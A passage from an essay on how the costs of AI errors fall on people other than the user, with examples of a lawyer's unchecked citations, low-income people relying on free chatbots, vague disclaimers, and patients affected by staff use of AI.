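The decision rule assumes that the same person receives the gains and bears the losses. That is true of a cook who follows a bad recipe, but a lawyer who saves time by not checking a citation can harm a client. Suppose an error costs $10,000 in total and the lawyer bears only a tenth of it. The lawyer's average loss is then $10 per citation, so a $75 check seems wasteful to the lawyer, although it would prevent an average total loss of $100. The lawyer would use a citation with only an 83% chance of being real and relevant, when 98% is needed to cover everyone's losses. Fines and professional sanctions reduce this gap by making the person who could have checked pay more of the cost.

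People who represent themselves bear most of the loss from their own errors, but they may have had little choice. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%, so people who couldn't afford an adviser or a subscription received the least reliable financial advice.

Users can agree to a risk only if they know roughly how large it is. Google warns them in fine print that "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 70% of people already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and some wanted to know how often and on which subjects. Users can't learn from a general warning whether the risk for their question is 1% or 40%. It also leaves the checking to them, which is harder when the links don't support the answer.

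People affected by someone else's use of AI may not even receive that warning. A patient usually can't tell whether a dose came from a chatbot, and the organisations in KPMG's report had not agreed to have false claims published about them. The time the nurse or consultant saved can't justify losses to patients or organisations unless they also benefit or someone compensates them. A hospital could meet part of this condition by telling patients how it uses AI, having staff check every dose, and paying for any harm the checks fail to prevent.
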